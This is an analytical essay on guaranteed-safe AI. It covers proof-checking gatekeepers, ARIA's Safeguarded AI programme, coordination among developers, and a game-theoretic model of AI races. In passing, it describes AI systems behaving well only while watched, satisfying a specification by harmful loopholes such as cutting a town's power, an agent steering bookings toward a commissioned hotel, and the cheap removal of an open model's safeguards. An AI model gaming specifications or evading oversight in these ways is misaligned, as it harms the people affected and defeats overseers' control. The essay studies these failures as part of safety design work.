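# Does guaranteed-safe AI need hard alignment and global coordination?

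## What a verified gatekeeper is and why coordination is in question

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving powerful AI the kind of safety evidence that regulators already demand for aircraft and nuclear plants. In its best-known form, an AI system may act only after a separate checking system, the gatekeeper, has confirmed a mathematical proof that the action keeps risk below an agreed bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, named and defined the family and argued for more work on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backed the idea with £59 million, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). A common objection is that the work is worthwhile only if powerful AI is very hard to make safe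 and every developer capable of building it agrees to use the method, and that these two conditions rarely occur together.

The proposals start from the problem that testing doesn't show how a model will behave on inputs nobody tried. Developers of mainstream AI, meaning AI without a safety guarantee, try a model on many inputs and fix the failures they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

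A guaranteed-safe system adds three components to the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next, or a set of candidate probabilities when nobody can justify a single one. The safety specification ψ is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and world model m, based on how well the policy meets the specification in that model. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number for the AI, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

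The verifier's output can be a proof certificate, a file that a trusted program of a few hundred lines can check, even if finding the proof takes an enormous search. People can therefore rely on the result without understanding either the AI or the proof. The definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. The position paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated attacks on the system at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can report after a finite time how much it has left unchecked.

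*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, turned these components into a workflow. Some AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, which people then audit. Other models search for proofs. A training process turns a powerful general model into a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify. AI systems that nobody has to trust therefore do most of the work, because the checker catches mistakes in their proofs. Only the audit can catch mistakes in the world model or the specification.

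### One decision on an electricity grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand constantly. If generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its target, 50 hertz in Britain, and a large enough drop causes blackouts. ARIA puts the cost of balancing the British grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. Real-time balancing is one of the candidate tasks in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals. In PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, researchers say the lack of safety guarantees has kept industry from adopting one promising AI technique.

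A toy case with invented numbers shows the steps. The world model tracks one quantity, the deviation of the frequency from 50 hertz, and allows surprises in wind and demand to shift it by up to 0.05 hertz each second. The specification forbids any deviation of 0.5 hertz or more. The initial deviation is at most 0.25 hertz.

The AI proposes shutting down two gas plants for the next hour to save money. With the remaining plants, the grid's automatic response would remove only a twentieth of any frequency deviation each second. The plan has no valid safety proof because it is unsafe. Eight unlucky seconds in a row could push a deviation of 0.25 hertz past the limit. The gatekeeper blocks the command and returns the reason.

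The AI then proposes to shut down one plant and hold a large battery in reserve, so that the response removes a fifth of any deviation each second. This plan is easy to prove safe. In one second, a deviation of at most 0.25 hertz shrinks to at most 0.20, and the worst surprise brings it back to at most 0.25. A deviation that starts within 0.25 hertz therefore stays within it and never reaches half a hertz. The checker confirms the proof, and the gatekeeper lets the command through.

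Control engineers call this kind of argument a barrier certificate. It consists of a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system, with a threshold δ that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most δ in every starting state.
- B is above δ in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ now, it is still at most δ one step later, whatever disturbance the world model allows.

In the toy case B is the size of the deviation and δ is 0.25. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, which makes a suitable B much harder to find. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) trained neural networks to supply the function and certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. They also tested the method on power-system models. The method relies on monotonicity, which means that raising any input or state variable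 never lowers the next state. Mathematicians can embed other systems in larger monotone ones, but this work is still some way from a certificate for a national grid, including its markets, operators and weather.

Such a proof holds only relative to its world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof for n steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a million per second, that minimum is about 99.6 per cent over an hour and about 92 per cent over a day, so short permissions are safer than long ones. The proposals also include a monitor, which compares incoming data with the world model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees, which is needed because switching off a grid's controller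 does not make the grid safe.

Researchers have since built the same arrangement for AI agents that book travel, send documents and spend money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design in which every action an agent requests must come with a proof that it respects a contract. In one example, a travel agency's AI agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. The contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 and the hotel has none, so no proof passes the check and the booking is not made. The checker does not need to detect the agent's motive. Users still have to trust the checker, the software that isolates the agent, and the descriptions of each tool's real-world effects.

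*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to some known dangerous one. This does not rule out a gatekeeper, which does not have to classify every agent. It can refuse whatever arrives without a proof, though it will also refuse some harmless actions. The paper's other finding, that agents with individual proofs of safety can still produce unsafe behaviour as a group, is more of a problem. It means that a developer's guarantee may depend on what other people's AI systems are doing, even when those systems have guarantees of their own.

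### The objection

Alignment is the task of making an AI system act as people intend. Hard alignment means that ordinary training and testing leave a high chance that powerful mainstream AI causes a catastrophe. Difficulty is a continuum, and *How Difficult is AI Alignment?* presents it as a scale from alignment by default to theoretical impossibility. The objection depends only on the probability of a catastrophic accident given mainstream AI, which is also a variable in the two-player model that Dalrymple used to analyse adoption.

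In this objection, coordination means that every developer able to build such dangerous AI adopts the gatekeeper. Agreement among most of the leading companies would not be enough if one capable company or government stayed out.

With these definitions the objection runs as follows:

1. The guarantee is worth its cost only if alignment is hard. If mainstream AI is safe enough already, developers give up money, time and capability for little in return.
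2. The guarantee protects people only if all capable developers adopt it. One uncontrolled system could cause the catastrophe that everyone else paid to avoid.
3. Hard alignment tends to come with races, in which developers compete for speed and refuse to adopt anything that slows them down.
4. Therefore the guarantee helps only in an unlikely combination of circumstances, hard alignment with full coordination.

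Premise 1 is plausible for catastrophic risks but too strong as a general claim. Even if nobody expected AI to threaten humanity, a grid operator might want a proof that the power will stay on.

A parallel from computer security supports premise 2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. It adds that companies underinvest in security because each gains from its rivals' precautions and would rather not pay for its own.

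Premise 3 has thinner support. It assumes that when safety takes longer, a developer who skips it gains a bigger lead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, describes AI races as a cause of unsafe and error-prone releases. This is evidence that racing makes AI less safe, but premise 3 requires evidence that hard alignment makes racing more likely, and a visible danger could just as well push developers towards agreement. One expert in the same study thought a little coordination would be enough to ease the race. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, also questions the common assumption that coordination is infeasible, and points out that some people in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

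The objection gets most of its force from premise 3, the claimed link between difficulty and racing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50 per cent chance of being hard and full coordination has a 40 per cent chance of happening. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 20 per cent. If hard alignment cuts the chance of coordination to 10 per cent, the chance of both falls to 5 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify a large expense, so work that is unlikely to help may still be worth doing. To conclude otherwise, the objector must also show that the cost is high or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

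The two conditions give four combinations, with different consequences for the gatekeeper:

| | Easy coordination | Hard coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | Everyone could adopt the gatekeeper, but mainstream AI seldom causes catastrophic accidents. The main benefit is reliability in places such as power grids and hospitals. | Some developers refuse the gatekeeper, and their systems seldom cause catastrophic accidents either. Deliberate misuse is the larger worry. |
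| **Hard alignment** | Every dangerous system passes through a gatekeeper. The guarantee does the most good here, though developers who can agree on this might also agree to stop. | Adopters keep their own systems within bounds, while a rival's unverified system can still cause a catastrophe. The need is greatest and the guarantee alone is not enough. |

According to the objection, the gatekeeper is worthwhile only in the lower left cell, and even there a global moratorium is an alternative. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes such a moratorium, enforced through control of computing power and mutual inspection, as a way to gain time for safety research. If all capable developers would accept a gatekeeper, they might also accept a moratorium, and the case for the gatekeeper would then depend on the benefits of AI that a moratorium would give up. The lower right cell is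 the harder problem, and the world would most probably end up there if alignment is hard and premise 3 is true.

The proponents saw this difficulty from the start. In the position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues wrote that solving the technical problems is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented", but they left the politics mostly to others. Dalrymple went further and made agreement part of the plan, hoping that a working demonstration would persuade rival powers that a safe path was quick and profitable enough to follow together. By May 2026, in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international consensus less likely and turned to strengthening society's defences.

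The proponents' writings suggest five possible substitutes for a voluntary agreement among all capable developers. The simplest is to make verification easier. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues expect that once good specifications and verification methods exist, verifying each new AI system will take far fewer resources, so developers will have less reason to skip it. For developers who would still skip it, laws could require those above some threshold of risk or capability to prove their systems safe before using them, but only where a government has authority over them.

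Rival governments might check each other's proof certificates without having to trust each other, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Chips could carry built-in limits on where and how long they run, and data centres could enforce legal caps on computing power. The remaining route is defence, in which verified AI helps to secure power, water and communications against unverified AI, including for people whose governments and companies never adopted a gatekeeper. Low cost, law, mutual checking and chips would all raise coverage, the share of dangerous AI systems that pass through a gatekeeper. Defence would have to work while coverage is still incomplete, and if it does, premise 2 is false.

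## What a guarantee covers when other AI systems have none

A proof of safety limits the harm that the verified system can do. It covers other people's systems only if the world model includes them. In the toy electricity grid example, the proof assumed that wind and demand would shift the frequency by at most 0.05 hertz each second. Suppose another company's unverified AI takes over many car chargers and switches them on and off together, so that the shift can reach 0.12 hertz each second. The verified controller still carries out its approved plan, but the proof's assumption is now false. If the frequency is already off by 0.25 hertz, six seconds in a row of the largest shift would push it past the 0.5 hertz limit.

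The engineers could write the attack into the world model. For people and other systems that are too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring a proof that holds for all of them. Once the set includes shifts of 0.12 hertz, the old plan has no proof. A plan with a bigger battery does have one, because the battery removes half of any deviation each second. A deviation of 0.25 hertz falls to 0.125, and the worst shift raises it only to 0.245.

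The guarantee can therefore cover a rival's interference with the grid, but this requires a bigger battery and holds only against attacks no stronger than the engineers allowed for. It does not stop the same rival AI from designing a virus. If the specification forbade pandemics from any source, the gatekeeper would have to reject every plan, because a grid controller cannot rule out a pandemic by managing its battery.

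### Ten developers

Premise 2 of the objection, that the guarantee protects people only if all capable developers adopt it, is about this wider kind of catastrophe. To see when it is true, suppose that ten developers can build AI capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Over the whole acute risk period, each verified system has a 0.6 per cent chance of causing one, and each unverified system has a 50 per cent chance. These figures come from the two-player model in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). The acute risk period is the time during which a single uncontrolled AI project could cause such a catastrophe.

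If the systems fail independently, the chances of staying safe multiply. With k verified and m unverified systems, the total risk is

1 − 0.994ᵏ × 0.5ᵐ.

At the other extreme, the unverified systems fail together, with a 50 per cent chance that all of them cause a catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance that none does. In an intermediate case, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each unverified system has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy.

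| Verified developers, out of ten | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if unverified systems fail together | Risk in the intermediate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 51% | 71% |
| 9 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The columns match once nine developers have adopted the gatekeeper, because a single unverified system has no others to fail with. They differ in how much the first nine adoptions help. With independent failures, each adoption nearly doubles the world's chance of escaping catastrophe, from one in a thousand at the start to 47 per cent with nine. Premise 2 would then be wrong, since partial adoption would do a great deal of good. If the unverified systems fail together, the first nine adoptions achieve nothing, and almost all the benefit comes with the tenth. The risk even rises slightly over those nine, because each verified system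 adds a small separate risk.

Hard alignment fits the assumption of shared failure better. Much of the uncertainty is about whether ordinary training and testing work on very powerful AI, and the answer will be much the same for everyone who relies on them. If a common training method produces systems that behave well only while people are watching, it will probably do so in all ten companies. The failures would not coincide perfectly, because developers take different amounts of care. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on AI models that anyone can download, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries. The intermediate case allows for this. Its average risk is 53 per cent, but in the half of that case where alignment turns out to be hard, one remaining unverified developer leaves a risk of over 90 per cent.

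The bottom row is uncertain too. If all ten verified systems relied on the same world model and specification, and failed only through the same mistakes, the total risk could be as low as 0.6 per cent. It could also be higher than 6 per cent, because agents that are each proven safe can still be unsafe as a group, as Franco and Gershenson found.

Engineers usually want failures to be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of redundant components, such as a car's camera and radar, where an accident happens only if both miss the obstacle. If two independent checks each miss 0.6 per cent of dangers, only 0.0036 per cent get past both. Rival AI developers do not back each other up in this way, because one developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe.

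### The weakest link

Economists call something a public good if everyone can enjoy it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe qualifies, since the catastrophe would harm the winner and losers of an AI race alike, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes in its model. In a weakest-link public good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares it to a city wall of varying height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point.

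In Varian's model, two people choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and the system works with probability P(min(x₁, x₂)). Person i gains vᵢ if it works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ.

Any effort above the other person's is wasted, so each person matches the other's effort, up to the level they would choose anyway. The person with the least to gain relative to cost therefore sets the limit. When people's costs differ, reliability falls as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is expensive. That matters for AI because the number of capable developers may grow. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns of a long period in which many actors can release catastrophically harmful AI and have reasons to do it. More encouragingly, the model also shows that if everyone has the same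 costs and values, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best for the group.

The weakest-link picture is exactly right when all failures have a common cause. Suppose alignment has some unknown difficulty, and each developer's method works up to a certain level of difficulty. A catastrophe then happens whenever the difficulty exceeds what the least careful developer's method can handle, so improving anyone else's method doesn't change the risk.

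*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI and compares unsafe development to an infectious disease, which can start in one country and spread to the rest. By contrast, it calls advances in formal verification a "single best-shot" good, where one success can serve everyone. Both descriptions fit guaranteed-safe AI, because one research group could work out how to build a good gatekeeper for the whole world, but every capable developer would still have to use it.

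### How dangerous AI gets past a gatekeeper

The unverified tenth system could come from a company that takes part, if the company releases an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The company can put a gatekeeper in front of the copy on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one.

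In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that companies across the economy already use these models and that much of the use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

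IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of the findings, describes the three companies that the committees examined. At Airbnb, customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending is a poor measure of how widely the models are used. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

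These figures suggest that regulators would struggle to find all the copies of a dangerous model once it was out. They are not evidence that the models are dangerous, because answering guests' questions is not a catastrophic risk. As evidence of danger, the committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was comparable in this ability to Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

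The chairs are campaigning for American alternatives, and the American developer has a commercial interest in the comparison. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now says the pace of AI progress has falsified this hypothesis.

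The committees note that adapted copies of a model keep the original's training and behaviour, which makes them likely to share its flaws. A thousand copies therefore do not add a thousand independent chances of an accident, but they do multiply the number of people who can deliberately misuse the model.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as releasing them openly. A thief who copied the weights of the general model in Dalrymple's workflow could run it without a checker. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their capabilities. A gatekeeper that checked each answer for harm would not stop this unless its specification also covered what a rival could learn from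 a very large number of harmless answers.

Dangerous AI can also do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it only internally, before a check at release would apply. Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* describes a security breach while OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with many of their safeguards switched off. To cover such cases, a gatekeeper has to control the model's actions from the first test onwards.

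A developer abroad may be beyond the reach of the law or agreement that binds the others. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to the House select committee. If every American developer adopted the gatekeeper and no Chinese developer did, a new dangerous capability might stay under control for about seven months. The lag is shorter in some areas. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every rival in a blind test of one kind of programming in July 2026, and Moonshot released the model's full weights the same month. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. This would slow the spread of open weights, but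 Chinese developers could still use the models.

A dangerous system can also pass through the gatekeeper with a valid proof if the specification is false or incomplete. The specification in the toy case limits only the grid's frequency. During a shortage, an AI could satisfy it by cutting off power to a whole town, since lower demand brings the frequency back up. An engineer would spot this gap, but gaps are harder to find when an AI does more open-ended work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable AI starts to optimise for it. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Systems with such flaws still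 count towards coverage, so even full coverage would not guarantee safety. The 0.6 per cent figure is realistic only if it includes the chance of these failures.

### Benefits that do not depend on rivals

For ordinary accidents, premise 2 is false. A verified grid controller prevents the blackouts that its own commands would have caused, and a verified medical device prevents its own overdoses, whatever software other people use. Suppose, using the figures from the ten developers, that ten separate power grids each face a 50 per cent chance of a serious blackout caused by their own controller, and that verification cuts this to 0.6 per cent. The expected number of blackouts is 5 with no verified controllers, about 0.55 with nine, and 0.06 with ten. The first nine adopters prevent almost nine tenths of the expected blackouts, and each of them benefits even if nobody else joins.

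Bridges are a historical parallel. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Travellers on a well-designed bridge were safer even if the next town had a bad one.

These local uses are also the easiest to verify. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, because the task is narrow and the dangerous states are known. The same authors expect early successes with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and with DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The secure computer helps its owner straight away. The synthesiser does little to prevent a pandemic as long as a terrorist can buy the same DNA from a supplier with an unverified machine, so its main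 benefit again depends on coverage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. A grid operator that prevents its own blackouts keeps much of the benefit, so it may not need an agreement with anyone. It may still choose a cheaper option, however. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security and safety when this lowers their initial costs.

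Operators of power grids, hospitals and drug supply chains have good reasons of their own to buy verified controllers. But even if most of them did, guarantees could still cover almost none of the systems most likely to cause a global catastrophe, which are the powerful general models of a few AI developers. A verified controller in a hospital would not put a gatekeeper around any of those models, although verified software could make the hospital harder for them to hack.

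Local use might still lead to wider rules. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety standards for nuclear power, aviation and food began at the local or national level and became international later. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Experience with verified grids and medical devices could give regulators tested methods and specifications to build on. But nuclear regulators were able to learn from an accident, which would be impossible after an irreversible AI catastrophe.

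## When adopting guaranteed-safe design pays: ARIA's two-player model

Unless the law requires a gatekeeper, a developer will adopt one only if it expects to do better with it, which depends on what its rivals do. In the original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple modelled this decision as a game between two players, who could be companies or governments. Each chooses either mainstream AI or safe design, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over.

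The programme's first theory of change rested on this game. Dalrymple hoped to create a worldwide scientific consensus that safe design was feasible, would be able to defend humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years, and would meanwhile yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value. He argued that this consensus would enable "a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium". A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If mutual safe design is an equilibrium, two players who trust each other to choose it have no reason to cheat.

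### The rules of the game

Dalrymple lists ten assumptions, which amount to the following:

- One player wins the race and the other loses. The winning AI has either a safe or a mainstream design, and either it causes an accident or it stays aligned. This gives eight possible outcomes.
- An accident is less likely with safe design than with mainstream AI.
- After an accident nothing else matters, and both players get 0.
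- Winning with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. Setting this value and the 0 only fixes the scale, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer.
- A player who loses to a mainstream rival, without an accident, keeps a fraction β of the winner's value.
- Winning with safe design and no accident is worth α, which is below 1 if the restrictions cost anything.
- A player who loses to a safe winner gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because safe design in Dalrymple's definition is multilateral.
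- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If both choose safe design, the outcome is safe.
- A player who chooses safe design alone seldom wins. If it does win, the outcome is safe.

The value of α depends on how long the restrictions last and how much they cost:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here T is the number of years the players restrict themselves to safe design, and α₀ is the fraction of mainstream AI's returns they still earn in those years. The discount factor γ is the value today of one pound due in a year. If mainstream AI yields a steady income forever, the first T years account for 1 − γᵀ of its value today, and later years for the remaining γᵀ. Safe design multiplies the first share by α₀ and leaves the second unchanged.

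| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Accident risk with safe design | 0.6% |
| Accident risk with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance that a lone safe player wins | 5% |
| β, value kept after losing to a mainstream rival | 10% |
| γ, annual discount factor | 1/1.0533, or about 0.949 |
| T, years of restriction | 10 |
| α₀, returns kept during those years | 16.9% |

The last two values describe what Dalrymple thought would be true after a successful programme. He took γ from the US federal funds rate, which was 5.33 per cent when he wrote. He chose the 50 per cent accident risk as the least confident figure possible, since the true risk cannot be more than 50 percentage points away from it, and did not base it on evidence about AI.

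With these values, γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.663. Safe design keeps about two thirds of mainstream AI's value, nearly all of it from the years after the restrictions end.

### The four payoffs

Each player's expected payoff follows from the chance of winning, the chance of avoiding an accident and the value of the outcome.

- **Both choose safe design.** The winner's outcome is worth 0.663 and the loser's 0.657, which average 0.660. Multiplying by the 99.4 per cent chance of no accident gives 0.656.
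- **A player chooses safe design alone.** It has a 5 per cent chance of winning, which contributes 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663, or 0.033. It has a 95 per cent chance of losing to a mainstream rival, which contributes 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.0475. The total is 0.080.
- **A player races alone.** Its 95 per cent chance of winning contributes 0.95 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.475. Its 5 per cent chance of losing to a safe winner contributes 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657, or 0.033. The total is 0.508.
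- **Both race.** If there is no accident, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, which average 0.55. Half the time there is an accident, so the payoff is 0.275.

Rounded to two places, these are the payoffs in the thesis:

| A player's own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying its rival, whether the rival chooses safe design or races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who pursues it alone catches nothing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, calls the same structure a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting even if the other cooperates, although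 both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and in this one mutual racing is the other. Which of the two the players reach depends on how far they trust each other. Safe design gains a player 0.148 if the rival is also safe and costs it 0.195 if the rival races. If q is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, the player should do so only if

0.148q > 0.195(1 − q),

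which means that q must be above about 57 per cent. A player who thinks the rival equally likely to go either way expects 0.368 from safe design and 0.391 from racing, so it races. A cooperative equilibrium can therefore exist without anyone reaching it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, draw a similar conclusion from their own two-country game. Even when the United States and China would both gain from restraint, they argue, each needs a way to verify that the other is keeping to it.

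The game also supports premise 2 of the objection, that the guarantee protects people only if all capable developers adopt it. If both players race, the chance of an accident is 50 per cent. If one switches to safe design, the chance is still 47.5 per cent, because the racer will probably win. It falls to 0.6 per cent only when the other player switches too.

### What harder alignment does to the game

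When both players believe alignment is hard, its difficulty makes coordination more likely in this game, the opposite of what premise 3 of the objection claims. Raising the accident risk of mainstream AI makes racing less attractive and leaves the payoff of mutual safety at 0.66.

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Lone safe player | Lone racer | Both race | Trust needed to choose safe design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
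| 0% | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.55 | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | None |

The type of game depends on the accident risk. Below about 34 per cent, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and each player races even if it is sure the other will not. Between 34 and 93 per cent, it is a stag hunt. Above 93 per cent, there is no conflict, because safe design is the better choice even against a racer.

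The lower threshold is close to the share of AI's value that safe design gives up. A player who abandons safe design while the other keeps to it will almost certainly win, so it is in effect trading a nearly certain 66 per cent of the value for a gamble on all of it. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of losing everything is less than about a third. The harm of losing to a mainstream rival does not affect this threshold, because the rival has chosen safe design. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reached the same result with a simpler game, in which the loser's payoff does not affect the point where the dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

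Dalrymple also plotted how the game depends on accident risk, but for much more patient players, who discount the future by only 1 per cent a year. They lose little from ten years of restriction, and α is about 0.92. The game is then a stag hunt when accident risk is between about 9 and 90 per cent.

All these figures come from changing only the accident risk. If whatever makes alignment hard also makes safe design slower to develop, T will rise too. With T at 18 years and the original discount rate, the game becomes a stag hunt only when the accident risk reaches 51 per cent, so at 50 per cent it would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Other models of AI races relate difficulty to racing in different ways.

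### Why safe design can pay even if alignment is easy

This game also casts doubt on premise 1 of the objection, that the guarantee is worth the sacrifice only if alignment is hard. Even if mainstream AI never causes accidents, both players prefer mutual safety, with a payoff of 0.66, to mutual racing, with a payoff of 0.55. Two racers have even chances of winning, and the loser keeps only 10 per cent of the value. Two safe players give up a third of the value but hardly care who wins.

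The preference for mutual safety therefore doesn't require alignment to be hard. With no accident risk, however, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither player would keep an agreement that nobody enforced. Hard alignment makes the agreement stable without enforcement.

Setting β to 1 removes the rivalry, so losing to a mainstream rival carries no penalty, as might be the case between close allies. Suppose the accident risk is 50 per cent. If the rival chooses safe design, a player gets 0.656 from safe design and 0.508 from racing. If the rival races, the player gets 0.508 from safe design and 0.500 from racing. Safe design is now the better choice whatever the rival does, although its small advantage against a racing rival disappears if β is below about 0.96. At accident risks below about 34 per cent, both players prefer mainstream AI. Without rivalry, premise 1 is therefore correct,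 and safe design is worthwhile only if it prevents enough accidents to outweigh its disadvantages.

At low accident risks, all of the benefit comes from sharing. If players could agree to share the proceeds of mainstream AI just as generously, each would expect a payoff of 0.995 with no accident risk, compared with 0.66 from mutual safety. They would need a treaty on sharing but not a gatekeeper. Safe design beats shared mainstream AI only when the accident risk is above about 34 per cent, which is also where the stag hunt begins. At lower risks, the case for verification depends on players being able to agree to share with safe design but not without it.

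The 99 per cent share is a political condition that someone would have to negotiate, because verification does not ensure that a winner is generous. A government could write a specification that serves only itself, and the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple warned that if the machine-learning part of the programme succeeded, it would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. He wanted a careful process for deciding what to release, and he funded research on how the people affected by an AI system could help write its specification.

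If a safe winner were as selfish as a mainstream one, leaving the loser only 10 per cent, then at a 50 per cent accident risk mutual safety would be worth 0.36 and racing alone 0.48, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. It would become a stag hunt only once the risk reached 62 per cent. But the winner does not have to be as generous as Dalrymple assumes. At a 50 per cent risk, cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the loser gets at least 49 per cent of the winner's value.

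### How the programme was meant to change the game

ARIA could not change the accident risk of mainstream AI, so the programme aimed to raise α, the share of value that safe design keeps. With the other parameters as in the thesis, α determines the type of game. Below about 28 per cent, it is what Dalrymple calls a deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual racing to mutual safety. Between 28 and 51 per cent, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 51 per cent, it is a stag hunt.

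In his account, people in 2024 thought that safe design would take 30 years and meanwhile earn 3 per cent of what mainstream AI could. This makes α about 23 per cent, which is a deadlock. A successful programme would change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6 per cent, raising α to about 54 per cent, just inside the range for a stag hunt. He expected the reality to be better still. At 54 per cent the temptation to race is still strong, and each player needs to be about 87 per cent sure that the other will cooperate, compared with 57 per cent under the figures he expected in reality.

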